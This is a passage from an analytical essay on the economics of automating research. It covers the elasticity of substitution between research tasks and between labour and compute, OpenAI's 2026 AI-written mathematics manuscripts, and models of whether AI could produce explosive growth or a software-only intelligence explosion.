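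Complementarity alone cannot explain that decline, but the finding that ideas get harder to find can. It also explains why chip density grew steadily while research effort rose 18-fold. But it does not explain the results for AI coding tools, because the GitHub study covered about 30 weeks, and useful programs cannot have become much harder to think of in that time. The finding also does not explain why the A-Lab had to wait for its furnaces.

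A good tool can also seem less effective than it is because the remaining problems are harder. In Jones's account, better AI speeds up progress at first, but researchers then reach the harder problems sooner. He expects this to undo part of the gain for outcomes that grow exponentially, such as chip density and income per person.

We can gauge the size of this effect from the estimate of r for the whole American economy, about 0.32. Suppose a tool permanently doubled the country's research, while spending on research kept growing as before. Productivity would eventually be 2^0.32, or 1.25, times as high as without the tool, and growth would then return to its old rate. If the extra 25% arrived over several decades, it would be hard to find in the statistics. We should therefore not expect even a very useful single tool to cause a lasting acceleration.

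The ceiling on σ is also slightly higher if research got harder over time. If economics became ten times harder while computers were spreading, a tenfold rise in its output would mean the tools had made research 100 times as productive. With regression at a 10% share, σ would then be about 1.4 instead of 1.2.

Slow adoption is enough to explain why robotic laboratories have not produced an explosion in research progress, and it may explain much of the same result at AI companies, where heavy use of agents began only in 2026. It cannot explain the cases of calculation and FORTRAN, because economists have used computers for decades and FORTRAN spread within two years. The sequencing case is less clear. Researchers adopted sequencing quickly, but a drug takes about a decade to develop after someone finds its target. Human trials take up much of that time, so the delay partly reflects tasks that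 sequencing did not automate.

Jones and Tonetti give a reason why automation may bring little gain at first, even when companies adopt it promptly. A company hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine is slightly cheaper than a person, so the switch saves almost nothing. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the industries Jones and Tonetti studied. At that rate, a robot that costs as much as a technician today would cost about a quarter less than a technician in ten years. This explanation fits laboratory robots better than computers, which soon became far cheaper than the people they replaced.

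Poor measurement could be hiding some progress, most plausibly in fields whose output is hardest to define. Economics could be three times as productive as in 1950 without anyone being able to prove it. Counts of new drugs leave out better diagnosis, and counts of software releases leave out how much each one contains. But chip density, which engineers can measure quite precisely, did not accelerate, and people would notice a gain of several thousand times even in economics. Poor measurement therefore makes it hard to tell a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1, but it does not make a σ of 2 plausible.

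Even if σ is about 1, some combination of these four explanations can account for the final output in every case. So the historical record is consistent with research tasks being strong complements, but does not establish it.

The places where unfinished work piled up provide better evidence. Physicists with fast computers waited for people to read photographs. Microprocessor projects came to employ twice as many verification engineers as designers. At the software company that doubled its pull requests, each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Complementarity predicts such queues, but none of the four rival explanations does.

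But the queues also led people to automate the next task. Physicists wrote track-finding programs, and software companies turned to AI reviewers. Research tasks may therefore be strong complements over a few months and weaker ones over a decade, once people have had time to reorganise the work. Erdil and Barnett's argument concerns a feedback loop that could finish within a few years, so how strongly tasks complement each other over a short period may matter more.

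### Estimates from teams of scientists

The most direct estimates of σ in research come from Ahmadpoor and Jones, in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019). They studied how team members' abilities combine, using citations to measure the success of papers and patents. Because most researchers work with different co-authors over a career, they could estimate both how good each person is and how much a team depends on its weaker members.

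Suppose one scientist's papers usually receive 90 citations and another's usually receive 10. If their abilities were perfect substitutes, we would expect a joint paper to receive 50, the ordinary average. At σ = 1 it would receive 30 (the geometric mean). At σ = 0.5, roughly what Ahmadpoor and Jones found in the median field, it would receive 18 (the harmonic mean), much closer to the weaker scientist's usual 10.

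Jones thinks the same principles apply to machines, but there are two reasons to doubt this. The formula assumes that σ is the same for improvements of every size, yet a computer differs from a person with a desk calculator far more than scientists differ from one another. Each scientist also contributes to many tasks at once, so how well one scientist makes up for another may be a poor guide to how well abundant calculation makes up for bad data.

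Scientists also choose their co-authors and projects. A successful professor may give a student a minor problem and keep the most promising ones for herself and her best colleagues. The paper with the student would then receive few citations because the problem was minor, but it would look as though the student had held the professor back. The estimates are good evidence that research teams have weak links, but they are too imprecise to use for predicting how much a millionfold improvement in one task should help.

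Jones also suggests asking how much a single mistake matters. If failure at any one step ruins the whole project, as it can with a rocket, then σ is at most 1, because good work elsewhere cannot make up for the failure. Much research is like this, although a team can often repeat a failed step. The test gives only an upper limit, so it cannot distinguish a σ of 1 from one of 0.5.

Estimates for the whole economy can't replace evidence about research. Jones and Tonetti cite Young (2025), which estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5. But they point out that this differs from the elasticity between tasks, because companies can respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks.

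An experiment could answer the question more directly. Jones proposes dividing a research project into tasks, varying the quality of the work on each, and measuring the effect on the result. PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine learning papers, already divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. Researchers could give some of those tasks to a strong AI system and the rest to a weak one, and calculate σ from how often the replications succeeded.

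### Mathematics, where almost nothing needs a laboratory

Pure mathematics is a useful contrast because it consists almost entirely of thinking. Jones names it as a field where a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously. Suppose a mathematician spends fifty weeks proving a theorem and a colleague spends two weeks checking the proof. If AI finds proofs instantly but people still have to check them, the same 52 weeks of work yield 26 theorems instead of one. The gain is this large even at σ = 0, because finding the proof was 96% of the work. By comparison, making everything before human trials free would produce only 1.37 times as many drugs.

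AI made proofs far cheaper in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results and put the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

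Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. For the rest, readers had to rely on the written argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

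Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. If he is right, AI has answered many open questions in a very short time. But mathematicians have not yet independently checked most of the results, and the advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them.

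### Did checking become the limit?

For the results without a formal proof, checking by people is now the slow step. If 58% of the manuscripts lack one, a specialist who spent two weeks on each of these roughly 420 manuscripts would need about 17 years to check them all. Poor writing makes the checking harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. But the mathematician Hector Pasten thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than OpenAI's earlier ones had.

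AI can also do much of the checking. The model wrote the Lean proofs for the ten results in August. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* gives OpenAI's figures for a larger problem, a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. The model needed about 88 hours to find a proposed solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. If AI can formalise most proofs this quickly, people will no longer have to check the logic of each step.

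Mathematicians will still have to make sure that the computer checked the right thing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean proof and found that they do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. The mismatch therefore probably doesn't invalidate the result, but mathematicians who read the paper may be studying an argument that no computer has verified.

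A similar dispute followed OpenAI's announcement in late October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of physicists released the Lean code in November. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid without settling whether it proves what people wanted to know. Woit also notes that other groups used AI agents to write explanations of the proof within hours of the code's release, so AI may also reduce the work of understanding proofs.

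It is less clear that choosing problems has become a limit. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected OpenAI's model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were very specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI already does some of the choosing, though not always well. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). But a low proportion of interesting results matters less when each one takes few resources to produce, provided that people can find the good ones without reading the rest.

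### What mathematics changes

If most of the results hold up, mathematics is a counterexample to the claim that automating research tasks brings only marginal gains. It is still consistent with complementarity, since one wrong sign ruined three manuscripts and more proofs are of limited use without people or software to check them. Progress could jump anyway because the task that AI took over had made up most of the work. In most of the older cases, the automated task was probably a much smaller share.

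The size of the jump also depends on what mathematics is for. It is probably large if the aim is to produce reliable answers, but it is much smaller so far if the aim is for mathematicians to understand why the answers are true, because they have to study the proofs at human speed. Working on a hard problem can also lead people to new techniques and questions, and they may miss some of these if they only read the solution.

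Erdil and Barnett's general claim therefore needs a condition. When tasks are strong complements, automating some of them brings a limited gain if the remaining tasks are expensive, but it can bring a very large gain if they are cheap. Past automation of programming and laboratory work is a good guide to AI research only if the tasks that AI does not take over make up a large part of the cost of AI research.

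Faster progress in one field also need not speed up the whole economy. Jones points out that bottlenecks are probably nested, with slow tasks limiting progress within each field and slow fields limiting the economy as a whole. In his example, people depend on many organs, so curing heart disease would extend lives only until cancer or dementia became the limit. Making proofs easier to produce may help engineers and computer scientists considerably, but it would not shorten the trials of a new cancer drug.

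## Whether small gains from partial automation predict small gains from complete automation

The jump in mathematics suggests a general reply to Erdil and Barnett. If research tasks are complements, automating only some of them brings small gains, because the tasks people still do limit overall progress. The gains should become large once machines take over all the remaining tasks. People who expect an explosion and people who doubt it should therefore both expect modest gains so far, and we can't tell from those gains which of them is right.

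Someone who gives this reply can accept that research tasks are strong complements, as Erdil and Barnett infer from history, and deny only that this makes a software-only singularity unlikely.

### Why the last tasks matter most

Suppose one of the baker's trials consists of ten tasks that take an hour each, and machines make them instant one at a time. The first machine shortens the trial from ten hours to nine, so she can run 1.11 times as many trials. The ninth shortens it from two hours to one, which doubles her output and brings it to ten times the original. If a tenth machine took over the last task, nothing would limit her output. Someone who saw only the 43% gain from the first three machines might have concluded that kitchen machines don't matter much.

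Benjamin Jones makes a similar calculation for research, with σ at 0.5 and wages at two-thirds of spending. Suppose AI takes over 25% of people's tasks, and machines become infinitely productive at everything they do. The only remaining cost is the other 75% of people's work, which used to take up 2/3 × 0.75, or half, of the budget. The opening section gave the limit on the gain as (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)), where 1 − s is the share of spending that does not become free. Here that share is 0.5 and the exponent is −2, so progress can become at most 0.5^(−2) = 4 times as fast. If AI takes over 90% of people's tasks, the remaining share is 2/3 × 0.1, or one-fifteenth, and the limit is 225 times as fast.

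The table extends the calculation to other values of σ.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Limit at σ = 0 | Limit at σ = 0.3 | Limit at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 4.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 15 | 48 | 225 |
| 99% | 150 | about 1,300 | 22,500 |

At σ = 0.5, the limit quadruples each time the share left to people halves. A lower σ makes the late gains smaller but does not remove them. Even if tasks are perfect complements, the limit rises from 1.5 to 150 as AI takes over 99% of the work people still do.

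Two economists could both accept these numbers even if one thinks AI will eventually do all research and the other thinks it will never get past half. They would predict the same gains until AI reaches the halfway point, so the size of the gains before then couldn't tell us which of them is right.

Actual gains would be smaller than these limits, because no machine is infinitely productive. Jones also considers the case where AI takes over every human task but machines keep only their present average advantage over people. If machines do half of all research tasks today, progress would then become 2.25 times as fast. Complete automation matters mainly because it removes the limit on gains. After that, doubling the productivity of all machines doubles the rate of progress, whatever σ is.

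The 225-fold limit also requires every kind of research machine to improve. Suppose half of non-wage spending goes to buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot make cheaper. Automating 90% of people's tasks would then speed up progress at most 18-fold, and automating all of them at most 36-fold.

Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, roughly the change in economic growth that came with the Industrial Revolution. At σ = 0.5, this is possible only once AI takes over about half of people's research tasks. If AI takes over 60% of the tasks, machines also have to become about 100 times as productive, but at 80%, about 10 times is enough. In this range, automating more tasks speeds up research far more than improving machines at the tasks they already do.

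He applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" imagined by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which millions of AI systems think at 10 to 100 times human speed. If more than half of people's research tasks require something other than a computer, even these geniuses could not make research ten times as fast. But the threshold depends heavily on σ. At σ = 2/3, AI would need to take over only about 30% of people's tasks to achieve that speedup.

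### How close is research to complete automation?

We can't tell from research budgets how much of the work machines already do. In Jones's model with σ = 0.5, wages make up two-thirds of spending whether machines do half of all tasks at a quarter of the cost of people or nine-tenths of them at 1/324 of the cost. Cheap machines take up little of the budget, so a field could be almost completely automated while its accounts looked much as they had decades earlier.

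Sceptics can answer that people's share of the work may not be shrinking towards zero, because automation keeps creating new tasks for people, such as verifying chips and reviewing AI-written code. If these tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, research will never reach the bottom rows of the table. This is a better reason for pessimism than the small gains themselves, although machines later took over some of the new tasks too.

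If the reply is right, large gains should appear well before automation is complete, so its supporters can't blame every disappointing result on incomplete automation. Suppose AI did nine-tenths of people's work in a field at negligible cost, while all other costs stayed the same. Research per dollar should then rise 2.5-fold at σ = 0 and about sixfold at σ = 0.5. A much smaller rise would mean that the tasks left to people were more expensive than expected, or that researchers had run into harder problems.

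### A slow explosion

How soon the large gains arrive depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. In a preliminary draft from March 2026, Jones and Tonetti simulate this for the American economy, with σ set to 0.3. They describe a flywheel in which new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including some of the research that produces ideas.

In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of automation in American private business since 1950. Growth speeds up for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did. Growth then becomes explosive: each doubling of income takes less time than the last, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Even in this extreme case, the explosion takes more than three decades because it cannot happen until machines take over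 the last tasks that limit output.

A modest acceleration could still matter a great deal. Benjamin Jones calculates that if productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, people would be about 50 times as rich after 150 years, rather than about 15 times.

In Jones and Tonetti's framework, a task that machines never took over would prevent the explosion unless people kept getting much better at it. The historical record suggests this is unlikely. Since 1950, all sources of productivity growth other than better machines, including people's improvement at their own tasks, have together contributed about −0.1% a year in private business. If this continued, an economy that had automated everything it could would eventually almost stop growing, however good its machines became.

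These results depend on how fast machines took over tasks in the past, which official statistics don't measure. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes a report, to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this a "heroic measurement". Their figures imply that machines in private business took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

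A moderate error in the automation rate would considerably change the estimates of how fast people and machines improved. Jones and Tonetti measure labour's productivity growth at 2.3% a year, but part of this growth arose because people could concentrate on fewer tasks. To remove that part, they subtract the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. At a rate of 1.7%, they subtract about 2.4 percentage points, which leaves nothing for people's own improvement and implies that machines improved at least 3.7 points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT overcounted and the true rate was 1%, they would subtract only 1.4 points, and the minimum gap between the two rates of improvement would fall to 0.9 points.

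A more basic objection is that past automation may be a poor guide to the pace of AI. Engineers had to design a combine harvester for one job and a welding robot for another. An AI system that can follow written instructions might take up many office and research tasks at once, and an improvement can reach every copy the same day. The computer-industry simulation allows for a break with the past, but its pace of automation is still based on an earlier generation of machines. On the other hand, hospitals and building sites may never automate as fast as computer makers did, so even the slower simulation could be too fast for the economy as a whole.

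### An explosion within six years

Other economists reach a much earlier date by starting with software research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Better AI software might help engineers design better chips, for example, which could then run more AI researchers. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

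A simplified example shows why combining the loops matters. Suppose r, the returns to research effort, is 0.8 for AI software, which is too low for software alone to produce an explosion. If each doubling of effort also brought 0.3 doublings in the amount of hardware, through better chips and higher revenue, the supply of AI labour would double 1.1 times, enough for progress to accelerate.

Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough.

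The simulation assumes that AI already does all software research, which is not yet true, so the six-year figure cannot be used to predict when a singularity will happen. The result does show that strong complementarity does not rule out explosive growth.

Erdil might not disagree with much of this. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2023 paper by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu among several that point out how AI could cause explosive growth by automating both research and the production of goods. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett doubt that software could advance far ahead of everything else. Erdil does disagree with Davidson and colleagues about how broad automation has to be, because their argument requires only a little automation outside software.

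### Taking over more tasks, and doing them more cheaply

In October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* returned to the question for AI research with a fixed number of people and a fixed stock of hardware. It separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing, so it includes doing the same task better as well as doing it with less computing. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

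Capability alone is not enough, because the same hardware has to cover more tasks. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough hardware to run AI equivalent to another 1,000. The company can at most double its research, however many tasks the AI learns to do. Efficiency alone is not enough either. If the company could run unlimited AI researchers but people still had to do 10% of the tasks, it would get a one-time increase in research of at most about 370-fold at σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

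In this model, people's share of research tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Progress can still explode without complete automation, as long as that share shrinks fast enough and no fixed part of the work stays with people forever.

Tadepalli compares the growth of AI efficiency with the growth of research staff. AI has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 1.07, so each doubling of research brings slightly more than one doubling of efficiency. This ratio is the r from the opening section, applied to the cost of running AI. It is barely above the threshold of 1, and lowering it by about 6% would prevent the explosion in the model.

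Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's estimates of the task length, in human working time, at which AI succeeds on 50% of attempts. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks from the time that skilled people took on 96 of METR's tasks. On these figures, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that previously only people could do.

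Some of that improvement came from training AI on more hardware, so Tadepalli credits only 46% of it to software. Even so, each doubling of research cuts the share of tasks that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5. Because tasks are complements, this raises the limit on research 11-fold, which is far more than an explosion requires.

The estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges that cover the published evidence, and progress exploded in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns that this percentage is not the probability of an explosion. In 37% of the runs, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, and the reverse happened in 7%.

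Better data on efficiency would help most. The four estimates that Tadepalli combines range from about 9% to more than threefold a year, and knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress explodes in the model. Knowing σ would remove only 2%. With Tadepalli's central values for everything else, capability would improve fast enough for an explosion even at σ = 0, where each doubling of research would raise the limit by 1.35 doublings. If this is right, even proof from the historical record that research tasks are perfect complements would not rule out an explosion.

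### How fast, and how completely

The dispute is therefore more about how quickly people's share of tasks shrinks than about how strongly tasks complement each other. Jones and Tonetti infer a pace for American business at which people's share of the remaining tasks halves in about 41 years. In Tadepalli's calculation, people's share of AI research halves in about 100 days at the recent pace, with companies also adding hardware.

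The two figures differ largely because they describe different work. The economy includes nursing and plumbing, which AI has hardly touched, while METR's tasks mostly involve software. Tadepalli's figure is more relevant to a software-only singularity, but it probably overstates how fast people's share of AI research is shrinking. METR counts a task as within reach when AI succeeds half the time, and a company would still need someone to find the failures.

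Tadepalli also assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI, so AI takes over the short ones first. But Owen's interviews suggested that choosing what to work on matters a great deal in AI research and takes little time. An experienced researcher might see in five minutes that an experiment is not worth running. By length, this would be one of the first tasks to automate, yet AI still seems to be worse at it than at programming tasks that take hours. If a few short but difficult judgements remain with people, the share of working hours that AI can cover will overstate how close research is to complete automation.

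Some tasks may stay with people for reasons other than difficulty. AI cannot replace the volunteers in a drug trial, and a government may insist that people approve new medicines whatever AI can do. In AI research, companies may want people to check what their systems are building, even if this slows the work. These checks are partly a choice, so a company under pressure from competitors could drop them.

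If people always had to do some of the work, progress could not accelerate without end, but it could still speed up enormously. If people permanently did 1% of AI research and AI labour for the rest were unlimited, research effort could rise 100-fold with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0, and 10,000-fold with a σ of 0.5, provided that hardware for experiments did not run short first.

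## Computing hardware as the input AI researchers cannot replace

An AI company with unlimited AI labour would still have a limited number of chips. It would need them both to run its AI researchers and to test their ideas. A software-only singularity depends on whether research labour can make up for a shortage of experimental compute, the hardware that runs AI experiments. Erdil and Barnett concede that past automation does not directly settle this question.

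Suppose the baker from the opening section hires a thousand assistants but keeps her one small oven. She now has plenty of people to think of recipes, knead dough and judge bread, so her progress depends on whether they can learn as much from ten very carefully planned loaves as she used to learn from a hundred, and hardly at all on whether kneading can replace judging. The relevant σ is therefore the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute, which could be high even if the σ between tasks is low, or the other way round.

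Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and experimental compute. They point out that, of the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments help, but it does not show how much research would suffer without them. Erdil and Barnett instead use an estimate from American manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is about 0.7.

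### A ceiling on the speed of progress

When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of hardware limits how fast AI software can improve, however many AI researchers a company runs. The company cannot turn spare labour into chips, so the relevant formula is the one for money that stays where it is. If labour and hardware each start with half of the cost, unlimited labour makes progress at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times as fast. At σ = 0.7 the exponent is 2.33 and the ceiling is about 5. The table shows how quickly progress approaches the ceiling as AI labour grows. (The third row uses σ = 5/6, which rounds to 0.83.)

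| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Full automation could plausibly increase research labour a thousandfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware for running models could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. But the estimate assumes that all the hardware now serving customers would run AI researchers instead, and it includes no extra hardware for experiments.

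Erdil and Barnett write that with a σ of 0.7, a software-only singularity would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. They do not show the calculation, but a simple one gives a similar answer. Historical estimates reported by Chan and colleagues imply that, for a fixed amount of research effort, progress slows by about half each time software doubles in efficiency. A fivefold speedup would therefore wear off once software was five times as efficient. If efficiency had been tripling every year, that fivefold gain in efficiency would take about nine months instead of a year and a half. With a ceiling of 32 on the speedup, it would last until software was 32 times as efficient, which would take less than eleven months instead of just over three years.

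These ceilings depend heavily on assuming equal shares. If hardware starts at two-thirds of the cost, the ceiling falls from 5 to 2.6 at σ = 0.7 and from 32 to 7.6 at σ = 0.83. If it starts at a quarter, the ceilings rise to about 25 and 1,000. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would favour the lower ceilings, but the AI companies have not published a full breakdown.

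### Can better planning replace experiments?

Tom Davidson, who helped model the six-year explosion described in the previous section, thinks such ceilings are a weak guide to AI research. He explains why in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. Economists' estimates of σ for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal shares, these estimates imply that even trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up AI software progress by a factor of only 2 to 100. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, so he puts σ between 0.83 and 1.

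His view comes partly from asking AI researchers what they would do with abundant labour. They could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. He argues that a washing machine factory has no real equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so estimates from manufacturing probably exaggerate the bottleneck. This is a reasonable objection to borrowing the 0.7 from manufacturing, but it rests on informed guesses about AI research rather than measurements.

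Davidson also doubts that σ could stay constant over the relevant range. In the economic studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, whereas a software-only singularity would multiply it by many thousands. Labour in those studies is also measured by the number of workers, with no allowance for cleverer or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one.

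Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, probably because companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks, in which case the lower short-run value would hardly matter. His argument is weaker if finding new ways of working requires experiments. An AI company would presumably want to test a kind of experiment that uses less compute against the old kind before relying on it.

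Davidson's most important objection is that researchers need experiments, and hardware is only a means to run them. Suppose a company has enough chips to test 100 versions of a model a month. If better software halves the computing each test needs, the same chips can run 200 tests. Software progress would then multiply both labour and experiments, so the input that was assumed to be fixed would also grow.

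Better software lets a company run its old tests on fewer chips, but it also lets the company train a more capable model on the chips it already has, and tests on weaker models may teach it little about that one. If each useful test has to use 1% of the chips that the main training run uses, the company can run no more tests than before, however efficient its software becomes. The dispute over hardware is largely about whether tests on weaker models remain useful as the main model improves.

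Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can no longer run many near-frontier experiments, yet software progress has not slowed. This is fairly good evidence that near-frontier experiments and labour are not perfect complements. It is weaker evidence that researchers could manage with a fixed stock of chips, because the total computing available for experiments grew enormously over the same period, and researchers may have used that growth to improve their methods.

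He also argues that a company needs only one good route to better AI. If large experiments are scarce, researchers might extrapolate from small ones, write better software around existing models or improve the training data. They can choose whichever route best suits the inputs they have, whereas the formula assumes that a shortage of one input holds back everything.

Overall, Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software progress could multiply effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. In the simple calculation above, if progress slows by half at each doubling, that would require a ceiling of about 90,000, or σ of about 0.94 at equal shares. The bottom of the range he considers likely, σ = 0.83, would therefore be far too low unless experiments also needed less compute.

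### Ten years of spending at four companies

The only direct estimates of this σ come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. How much more computing the companies used per researcher in response should reveal σ. If the price of computing halves relative to wages, σ is 1 if companies use twice as much per researcher and below 1 if they use less than that.

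Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 2.58, which means that companies used about six times as much computing per researcher each time the price of computing halved relative to that of labour. On this estimate, labour and hardware are strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of hardware puts no ceiling on research progress.

They then repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw computing. They calculated the number of these experiments by dividing a company's research computing by the computing it uses to train its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

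The two answers differ because the price of a calculation fell, while frontier models grew so much that the price of an experiment near their size rose. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. By the cost-share test, an input with a growing share of spending is a substitute for the other inputs if its price is falling and a complement if its price is rising.

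Allowing for the size of the largest models lowered the estimate of σ from 2.58 to roughly zero. This favours the second analysis, because the estimate should not have changed if raw computing were the right input. Both analyses could still be wrong, since the companies' circumstances changed in many other ways over the decade.

The data are too thin to decide the matter. They consist of only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

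The assumed ratio is doubtful. It implies that experiments use a third as much computing as final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs, which is nine times as much for experiments, though the two sources may define the categories differently. The error would matter little if the true ratio had stayed the same for ten years, but nobody knows whether it did.

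Whitfill and Wu say their checks gave similar results, but in one of them, a different method of calculating computing prices lowered the main estimate of σ from 2.58 to 0.89. This is below 1, the dividing line in the dispute, although the standard error of 0.12 means σ could also be slightly above 1. With equal shares, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of around 300. Whitfill and Wu also co-authored the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

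### Returns to research when hardware stops growing

Even without a ceiling, progress accelerates only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's analysis in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes values below 1.

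Chan and colleagues use the average of these results to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They assume that software efficiency takes 4.5 months to double at first, and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They also assume that r stays the same and no other bottleneck appears. Under these assumptions, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today after nine doublings, or about 17 months.

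Hardware could be such a bottleneck, and it may also have inflated the estimates of r. The data come from years when companies acquired chips about as fast as they hired researchers, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may be due to the chips. If each accounts for half of the progress and σ is 1, labour alone has an r of only 0.6 to 0.95. Progress would then slow once the hardware stopped growing, even though it has no ceiling when σ = 1. If better software also reduces the compute that useful experiments need, both inputs grow together and the original estimates apply.

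The estimate from the best data, 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, also partly reflects experiments, because Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes, not by the number of developers or the hours they worked. The estimate therefore describes how quickly a chess program improves with more testing, whereas a software-only singularity would have plenty of AI researchers but perhaps little more testing. Epoch AI warned at the time that leaving out experiments could overstate the case for a singularity.

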